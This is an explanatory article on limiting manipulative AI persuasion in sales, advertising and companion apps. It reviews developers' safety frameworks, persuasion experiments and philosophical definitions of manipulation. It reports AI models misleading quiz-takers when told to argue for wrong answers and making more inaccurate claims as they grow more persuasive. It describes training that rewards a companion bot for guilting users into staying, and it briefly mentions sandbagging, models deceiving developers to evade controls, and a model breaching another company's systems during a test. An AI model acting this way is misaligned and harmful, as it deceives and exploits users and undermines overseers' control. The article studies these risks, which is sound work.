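# Limiting manipulative AI persuasion when advertising, sales and engagement pay for it

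## Persuasion as a safety risk and as a paid service

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models, to change what people believe or do. Safety teams at some AI developers treat a highly persuasive model as a danger, because a fraudster or a government could use it on millions of people at almost no cost. Advertisers, retailers, subscription businesses and companion app makers want much the same ability and pay for it. Often one company has both a safety team that sees persuasion as a danger and customers who pay for it, so anyone who drafts a limit on manipulative AI has to consider safety and revenue together.

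Persuasion, broadly, is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject, as when a pharmacist points out that the cheaper generic contains the same active ingredient. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, as when a booking site shows a countdown clock that restarts on every visit. Much ordinary selling, such as a jingle or a flattering photograph, is hard to classify, and scholars and regulators disagree about where to draw the line.

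### How firms earn from influence

Firms make money from influence in four main ways, and managers track a different metric for each. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

Advertisers pay a platform to show people their message, and they may pay for each thousand views, each click or each resulting sale. The basis of payment decides what the platform tries to raise. If it is paid for views, it tries to keep people on the product longer to make room for more ads. If it is paid for clicks, its income from a thousand views is 1,000 × the click rate × the price of a click. At 50 cents a click, raising the click rate from 2% to 3% lifts that income from $10 to $15. If it is paid only for sales, it tries to raise conversion, the share of contacts that end in a purchase or a sign-up. Unlike a banner, a chatbot also lets the firm behind it tilt the assistant's own advice toward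 a product whose maker pays, which is usually called steering.

An assistant that sells goods does the job of a shop clerk. The firm running it either owns the goods and keeps the margin, or sells for someone else and takes a commission. Its income per conversation is the conversion rate × the average order value × the margin or commission rate. If 10,000 people talk to the assistant, 3% of them buy, the average order is $80 and the commission is 10%, the firm earns $2,400. It can earn more by persuading more people to buy or by talking each buyer into a larger order.

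Retention means keeping a customer who might otherwise leave. Companies measure it by churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given month, and small changes in churn have a large effect on revenue. If churn is constant, the average subscriber stays for 1/churn months, so a $20 monthly subscription brings in $400 over its life at 5% churn and $500 at 4%. Cancellation requests therefore matter a lot to a subscription business. Some firms track a "save rate", the share of customers who ask to cancel but end up staying, and a chatbot that handles cancellations affects it directly.

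A companion product is a chatbot that a firm sells as a friend, partner or confidant. Users pay through subscriptions and in-app purchases, such as extra messages or a new look for the character, and some products also carry ads. The firm tries to increase engagement, measured by minutes of use a day, messages sent and the share of users who come back the next week. Unlike a shop, which needs a customer's attention only until the purchase, the firm earns money for as long as the user stays attached to the character.

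These numbers don't record how the influence worked. A sale counts the same toward conversion whether the customer bought after an accurate comparison or because of an invented deadline. This matters most when a firm trains a model to increase the number rather than only monitoring it. Training then favours whatever wording raises the number, with no extra reward for honest argument. Customers who feel cheated ask for refunds, complain and leave, which offsets some of the firm's gain from manipulation. The size of that offset depends on whether customers find out they were manipulated.

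### OpenAI's first framework

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

OpenAI rated a model's persuasive ability by the level of human work that the model could make cheap and plentiful. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, as in a campaigner's one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce persuasion up to its own level for almost nothing, so the company worried about price as much as skill. OpenAI scored each model again after adding safeguards and used the second score to determine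 what it could do with the model.

| Risk level | How well the model persuades | If safeguards leave it at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as well as a low-quality article | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | About as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet, or a talk with a randomly chosen person | OpenAI may release it |
| High | About as well as a "country-wide change agent" | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
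| Critical | Well enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | OpenAI must stop developing it |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative. Commerce becomes relevant at the Medium level, where the company expected a model to affect marketing, politics and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) much as hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would. OpenAI was free to sell such a model. The next level is far higher, rising from a typical writer to a person who can sway a whole country, and a model that matched a firm's best salesperson would fall between the two.

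### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scheme. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is now tracked only if it creates a risk that passes five tests. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale or cost with older tools. The harm must also be either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them call for solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

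OpenAI's wording points to the definition of severe harm, where its case is easiest to make, because an election swung by AI messages kills nobody directly and has no agreed dollar value. Persuasion also fits poorly with the test of immediacy, since a campaign takes weeks and opponents can answer it. OpenAI's case is weaker on whether the harm is "net new". A fall in cost can make an outcome new under its test, and that was the reason the company gave for tracking persuasion in 2023.

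In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. Most of this concerns politics. If a chatbot pressures someone into renewing a gym membership, the Model Spec is the most likely of these measures to apply, but it sets no threshold that would stop a release. The 2025 framework also has a lower tier, Research Categories, for abilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capability and sandbagging (a model's underperformance on safety tests) in that tier, but did not include persuasion there either.

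In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society and, in the copy on the forum LessWrong, that the old Medium risks belong elsewhere. But he argued that no social response can cope with a model that convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest, and that even the old High level was too serious to leave to society. He added that the framework has no point unless a developer tracks risks long before they become problems.

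Neither OpenAI nor the critic wants a catastrophe framework to deal with marketing, which sat at the Medium level. They disagree about whether OpenAI should keep measuring for the higher levels in the meantime, and the critic has the better case. OpenAI says it continues to study the persuasive and emotional effects of its models. But its framework commits it to testing each major release and publishing the results only for tracked categories, and persuasion is no longer one of them.

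### OpenAI's rules in 2026

Persuasion returned to OpenAI's documents in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to comply with California's transparency law for frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. This framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference among its examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks (cyber offence, weapons threats and loss of control) but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before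 release.

That view is reasonable for influence operations, because a covert campaign leaves patterns across many accounts. It is less convincing for a chatbot that talks customers out of cancelling, because the pressure happens in separate private conversations, inside the product of a business that pays OpenAI for the model.

OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also concluded that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, and the reasons reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) concern cyber capability and do not mention persuasion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,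 put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20%. OpenAI designed that monitoring for its most capable models and not for sales talk, but the figure gives some idea of how much computing close monitoring can take, and monitoring is also OpenAI's main answer to persuasion.

On 1 September, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version of its framework to place Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December.

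OpenAI had moved persuasion to its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One of these values is human agency, under which models should help users make their own decisions. In thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes the spec's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". This warning comes close to the commercial problem, because developers train models partly on user approval. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

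### Meta, Anthropic and Google

Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, leaves persuasion out of version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta says it also prepares for powerful capabilities in domains the framework doesn't cover.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed rules for governments to impose on large developers. The catastrophic risks it puts first are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The proposal also mentions deception, in the form of a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. Because this is a proposal for law, it does not determine what Anthropic's own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to examine.

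In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped the category, Google DeepMind announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A critical capability level is its term for an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), a model reaches this level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. Google labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

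Google argues that harm from manipulation arrives more slowly than other harms and that society can defend itself. It treats both points as reasons against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation, where security means protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering. Even so, Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its cyber and weapons thresholds. The argument does not apply to safeguards on the released product. Before Google publicly releases a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, its staff must write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it.

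The level has gaps for commercial persuasion. Google defines misuse as the work of "threat actors", and a retailer that tunes a Google model to push extended warranties hardly fits that description. In version 3.1, Google also added lower, tracked levels for significant but not severe harms, but only for weapons threats and for AI research and misalignment, not for manipulation. When Google weighs a release, it may also consider that rival public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. If rivals do not track manipulation, that provision makes a manipulative model easier to release.

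The threshold, however, depends on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or why. If training a model to sell also makes it better at changing beliefs where the stakes are high, a developer could cross the threshold with a commercial product.

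## Finding out whether the dangerous and the commercial skill are the same

Whether sales training could push a model past Google's manipulation threshold depends on whether selling uses the same skill as other kinds of persuasion. The answer also matters to anyone drafting a limit, because removing the dangerous ability might also remove the one that firms pay for. If a model has one general skill, every cap on it lowers sales, but if the two skills are separate, a developer can suppress the dangerous one and sell the other.

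If political and commercial persuasion are the same skill, the models that change political beliefs best should also sell best, the same techniques should work in both settings, and training on one kind of persuasion should improve the other. A technique that improves only one would point to two skills. The cleanest test would be to train a model only on sales records and then measure its effect on political beliefs. The largest experiments on AI persuasion, by a group around Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), do not include that test. They concern politics and charity, so they provide only indirect evidence about sales. They measure efficacy, which is how far a conversation with a model changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group.

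### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups, in points on that scale. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what increased the effect.

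| What the researchers varied | Gain (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own later training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same second model, on commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
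| Ten times the computing for the model's basic training (an estimate) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first three rows concern post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text. The researchers tried two methods of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not measurably improve persuasion. The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

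This method isn't specific to politics. A retailer with chat logs and purchase records could train a scorer to predict sales and use it the same way. The original scorer made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Rules that cover only the biggest developers would miss models like that.

The instruction to use facts worked better than every other strategy the researchers tried. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in the listener's own values, did worse than the bare instruction to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences. Each extra claim that a fact-checker could check was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

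This looks encouragingly like rational persuasion, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o became less accurate when told to use facts. Fact-checking software rated 62% of its claims accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others. The model also made more than 25 checkable claims per nine-minute conversation when told to use facts, or about one every 20 seconds. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points and the share of inaccurate claims rose to 30%, compared with an average of 16%.

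The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. The imitation training is better evidence because it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. A developer can therefore improve accuracy without giving up persuasiveness.

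### AI against professional persuaders

Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuades better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paid human persuaders well and let most of them prepare. Across 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants exchanged typed messages with a human or a model that tried to persuade them, without knowing which it was.

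| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

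The AI's lead came from the volume of text it sent. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI sent nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the coached debaters tied with it. Participants were bad at spotting falsehoods, and their sense that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

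The researchers then measured donations instead of opinions. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what a donation achieves in practice. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

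Fundraising is paid persuasion. A charity hires a firm like AppcoUK to turn conversations into money, much as a retailer hires a sales team. The AI did better than the canvassers on both of the numbers a sales manager would look at. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more of their pound. The AI was a general-purpose model with no special training in fundraising, which makes this the best evidence so far that commercial skill comes with general ability.

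The donation experiment still differs considerably from a sale. Participants were donating money the researchers had just given them, and they were paid to sit through the conversation. Shoppers also have needs of their own, compare products and can return what they buy. The canvassers had to type, which may not be how they work best. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test salespeople, and they note that experienced ones might do better. The coaching and the speed limit were tested on opinions, not donations.

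When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. That hardly matters for a one-off purchase, but it matters more to a subscription business, whose customers can decide every month whether to keep paying.

### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

The best evidence that the dangerous and commercial skills are different comes from an experiment with petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge people to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants signed on a separate website with their name and email address. The two studies included 14,779 people, and a conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by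 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

The researchers also asked how much people supported the petition's cause. The settings that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. In the first study, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instruction. The second study compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at raising support but the worst at raising signing, which rose by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, moving from a small request to a larger one raised it by 20.6, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

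Most of the change in opinion came from people who did not already support the cause, while most of the change in signing came from existing supporters. A similar split seems likely in a shop, where making someone want a product differs from closing the sale with someone who already wants it. Shopping assistants may also rely less on argument than the fact-heavy political persuaders did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that the assistants described the products they were promoting in less analytical language than the other products.

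There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the missing correlation. There were only eight strategies, and they differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation to correlate. More importantly, the split between beliefs and actions does not match the split between danger and commerce. A fraudster wants a bank transfer and a campaign wants people to turn out and vote, and both are actions, just like a purchase. So if changing beliefs and prompting actions are separate skills, sellers and fraudsters both need the second.

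The petition study does show that a developer whose safety tests only measure how far its model shifts opinions could miss changes in how well the model gets people to act.

### Honest and dishonest uses

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared honest and dishonest persuasion directly. People took a ten-question quiz and earned money for right answers. In most groups, a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive, chatted with them about each question. A hidden tag told the persuader whether to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

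People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when Claude argued for the right answers and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. Claude needed no extra training to mislead people, only a different tag. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly better than the human persuaders overall, but it was better than they were at misleading people.

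Deception made Claude less persuasive over time. Its lead over the humans started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, and the decline in people's compliance came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After someone had confidently resisted one of its false arguments, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A shop that relies on repeat customers might lose less by deceiving them. Many of the quiz questions were general knowledge, so people could catch the model out, but shoppers would find it much harder to check a claim about battery life or a loan.

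The same ability also does good. Liu and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a study in which readers rated GPT-3's vaccination messages as more effective than those of a public health authority. Costello also co-wrote a later paper showing that language models can talk people into conspiracy theories. If a developer prevented this by making its models worse at persuasion in general, the models would also lose the ability to talk people out of such beliefs.

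Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, and that a fact-heavy chatbot might leave people better informed. They note that this depends on what the chatbot replaces. Political advertising is often misleading already, so a chatbot that is sometimes wrong could still be an improvement.

### Whether it helps to know the person

If the dangerous part is personalisation, meaning messages that a model fits to the individual reader, a rule could restrict the use of personal profiles and leave other selling alone. This idea had good support a few years ago. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 wrote iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts. More extraverted people preferred the ad written for extraverts,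 and the same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. The preferences largely held up when the researchers told people that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities.

Later results for personalisation are weaker. It works only if different people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that earlier researchers have disputed whether they do. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods of personalisation in experiments on political opinions, from adding a person's views to the model's instructions to training on personal data. Personalisation added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared appeals for donations, and personalised messages raised more than generic ones in one study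 but not in the other. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) cites studies on both sides and treats the dispute as still open.

Results in advertising are similar. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Ads* that AI ads tailored to particular personalities only matched those of human experts. When both wrote ads around general principles such as authority or scarcity, people preferred the AI's version 59% of the time. The study compared AI with human writers, so it doesn't directly measure what personalisation adds.

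Much of the conflict probably comes from what each experiment compared. In the iPhone test, people chose between an ad for their own personality and one for the opposite personality. A mismatched message can be worse than no personalisation, as happened with the donation appeals, so this design makes the benefit look bigger than a comparison with a good general ad would. Matz and colleagues also asked people in that test which ad they preferred and did not record what they bought.

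The later evidence is better on politics, but it may not fully apply to shopping, where a model that knows what someone needs can recommend the right product even if that knowledge doesn't make its arguments more persuasive. A ban on personal profiles would therefore remove only a small part of a model's persuasive power, at least on political opinions, and might make it much less useful to shoppers.

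### Can a developer remove one and keep the other?

The evidence that the dangerous skill can be separated from the commercial one is strongest for methods of persuasion. In the political experiments, models did not become more persuasive by making things up or less persuasive by being more accurate. In the petition study, plain information about the issue was the least effective strategy for getting signatures, but it still produced about two-thirds of the gain from all the strategies together. If selling works the same way, a firm could drop false claims and lose little persuasiveness, and it could keep much of its effect even if it gave up psychological pressure. But a business that depends on converting customers would notice the loss of the remaining third.

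The argument against separating the two skills is that both rely on the same ability. Most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from producing many relevant claims quickly, which honest sellers, fundraisers and fraudsters can all use. Limiting the AI's speed brought it down to the level of coached debaters, but participants also said they learned less from it. A fraudster doesn't need a model that invents facts, because he can put his own false ones into its instructions, and his targets are poor at telling them from true ones.

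This second case is more convincing about the ability itself. The most plausible division is between belief and action, and it puts fraud and sales on the same side. Limits on methods can still work, because they govern how a particular product may use the ability. But a shopping assistant that obeys them would run on a model that could also argue for a fraud, so the developer would still need separate safeguards against that use.

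## Choosing a line between persuasion and manipulation

A limit on persuasion methods needs a criterion for which ones to forbid. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several, and the same sales chat can pass one and fail another.

They disagree partly because influence can do two kinds of harm. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly at Google DeepMind, distinguishes process harm, the wrong done by the method itself, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. On this account, manipulation always does process harm, even if it fails to change anyone's mind. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, someone might follow good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child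 is allergic to it.

El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to target process harm, which is harm to a person's reasoning, because outcomes are harder to observe and vary from person to person. For example, a chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and hurt another who is already underweight. Undermining people's reasoning also makes them more likely to choose badly, so reducing process harm should reduce outcome harm.

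### Influence that bypasses reason

El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI output manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to "subvert or degrade" the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decisions. Rational persuasion meets only the first condition.

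The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. The first kind works outside a person's awareness. The second stirs a feeling that the person notices but that pulls against her own judgement. A user who knows she feels guilty about closing a chat is being influenced in the second way.

The philosopher Robert Noggle describes more precisely what goes wrong in manipulation. In his view, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator pushes at least one of them away from that ideal, for example by lying or stirring up groundless fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind study, adopts his phrase "faulty mental state" for the result. Noggle's account works better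 for public health messages, because fear of a real and serious danger is not a faulty emotion.

The main objection is that real messages mix both kinds of influence. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame the client about his body in the same session, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Mental shortcuts are also often sensible. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom they cite, argues that under uncertainty, simple rules and experience often lead to better decisions than careful analysis. A shopper who buys the brand her sister recommends is using a shortcut sensibly. So an appeal to a shortcut can't be manipulation by itself, and the distinction depends mostly on the condition about degrading decisions, which requires some view of what a good decision is.

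The definitions also differ slightly in wording. The 2024 paper's definition is based on what an output is likely to do, while the 2026 study refers to "deliberately" circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. If a rule included the word "deliberately", a firm could answer that nobody meant its chatbot to pressure customers.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They count influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. They think that although the victim may lose money, the deeper harm is to the victim's autonomy.

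Drawing the line at hidden influence is appealing because it separates manipulation from arguments and threats, which people make openly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people cannot consent to influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it.

AI researchers still use the idea, though not always in the same form. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward "an objective that is hidden from the user". This definition emphasizes a hidden aim over a hidden method. The distinction matters for paid assistants because a label that discloses a sponsor reveals the aim, but a shopper who reads it may still not notice which drawbacks the assistant leaves out.

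The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one of his cases, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In another, baby-product ads follow a marketing expert around the internet as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises them and knows exactly how the targeting works, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

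Klenk also argues more generally that if manipulation must be hidden, whether a seller did wrong depends on how alert the buyer was. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride, for example, would not have manipulated her if she saw through it. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to be more alert instead of restraining sellers.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. If she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason or, if she couldn't resist, the other person has coerced her. This reply is consistent, but it isn't much use to an official who wants to protect a lonely user from a chatbot's obvious plea, because the plea wouldn't count as manipulation and, in most cases, wouldn't count as coercion either.

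A definition based on attempted concealment would avoid the salesman problem, because it wouldn't depend on whether the buyer notices the tactic. But as Klenk points out, Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must actually stay hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a more practical position and treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes fails, which is probably the best use of it. Hiding a tactic or a payment is evidence of manipulation, but a tactic isn't acceptable just because it is open.

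### Too little room for deliberation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this definition, manipulation comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign that warns of deer on the road clearly isn't, and a website redesign that draws customers to the most expensive products is somewhere in between.

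Sunstein objects to manipulation because it treats people as instruments of someone else's will and tends to make them worse off. He argues that people usually know their own situation and tastes better than the person steering them, and that a manipulator who had good reasons could simply have offered them.

The definition needs the word "sufficiently" because it would otherwise cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, or a vivid campaign against texting while driving. The standard is objective, so it depends on whether the influencer in fact left the person enough room for thought, not on whether the person believes so. Sunstein applies it to banks that, after a new Federal Reserve rule, urged customers to "STAY PROTECTED" by signing up for costly overdraft cover. He thinks it reasonable to call this manipulation, since the banks were trying to trigger alarm to their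 customers' detriment. He also applies the word to officials. If a health agency announces that a risk will triple when it rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, he counts that as mild manipulation, though possibly justified.

The obvious weakness is that "sufficiently" leaves the hard cases to whoever applies the test. Barnhill raises a less obvious one in *I'd Like to Teach the World to Think*, a reply to Sunstein. She argues that some responses are properly unreflective, and that one can manipulate a person by feeding "bad inputs" to such a response. Sympathy seems a good example. Most people don't deliberate about whether to care when a friend is upset, and there's nothing wrong with that. A companion chatbot that acts out distress gives a false input to this healthy reaction. The remedy is to remove the false distress, not to give the user more time to deliberate. Sunstein concedes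 in a footnote that his definition may not cover such cases.

### Indifference to whether people see reasons

Klenk's own definition depends on the influencer's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether his method reveals to her the reasons she may have for it. He would have chosen the same method even if it had shown her no reasons.

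Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that "careless" suggested laziness, though manipulators often plan with great care, so he now speaks of indifference. He compares it to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without trying to deceive anyone but also without caring whether the news is true.

This accounts for the father and the marketing expert because it doesn't require anything to be hidden. It also fits commercial AI well. A firm that trains a sales chatbot only to raise conversion builds this indifference into the training objective, where an auditor can find it without guessing what anyone was thinking. A tester without access to the training can learn something by varying the customers' needs. If the chatbot pushes a product just as hard on customers who have no use for it, its method doesn't depend on whether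 they have reason to buy.

Klenk accepts that his test is very broad. Parents who steer small children count as manipulators, as do officials who choose a default option because people rarely change it. He suspects that manipulation in this sense is often permissible, so banning it outright would go much further than he does. The test also has a gap, because it covers only the reasons for doing what the influencer wants. A sincere salesman who carefully explains every advantage of his product, and none of its faults, seems to pass.

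### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues ask how an AI system might come to manipulate people without its designers intending it. They describe four elements that a definition of manipulation could use, but don't settle on one definition. They also discuss ways to measure each element and the problems with doing so.

An incentive exists if influencing a person would increase the reward that the system receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, for the parts of the world they affect and for the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from a decision, through that thing, to the reward. For a companion trained to maximise time spent, one path would be:

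reply → user's guilt → user stays longer → reward

When making users feel guilty raises a model's reward, training can favour replies that do so, though the model may never discover the tactic. Language models also learn manipulation without such an incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in their training data.

A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition excludes accidental effects and implies nothing about consciousness. One proposal that Carroll and colleagues review treats an action as intended if the system performed it, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. That is hard to check in a language model, which has no explicit list of goals to inspect.

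Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Under one definition of harm, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying that definition means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult because people's opinions and tastes change anyway.

Carroll and colleagues describe several difficulties in defining manipulation. An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without intent would include behaviour that a system stumbled into while exploring at random. It isn't clear what a person must not know for influence to be covert, since she might know that a system is operating but not how it makes decisions or how the developer trained it. Which changes in people's beliefs count as harmful is a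 political question.

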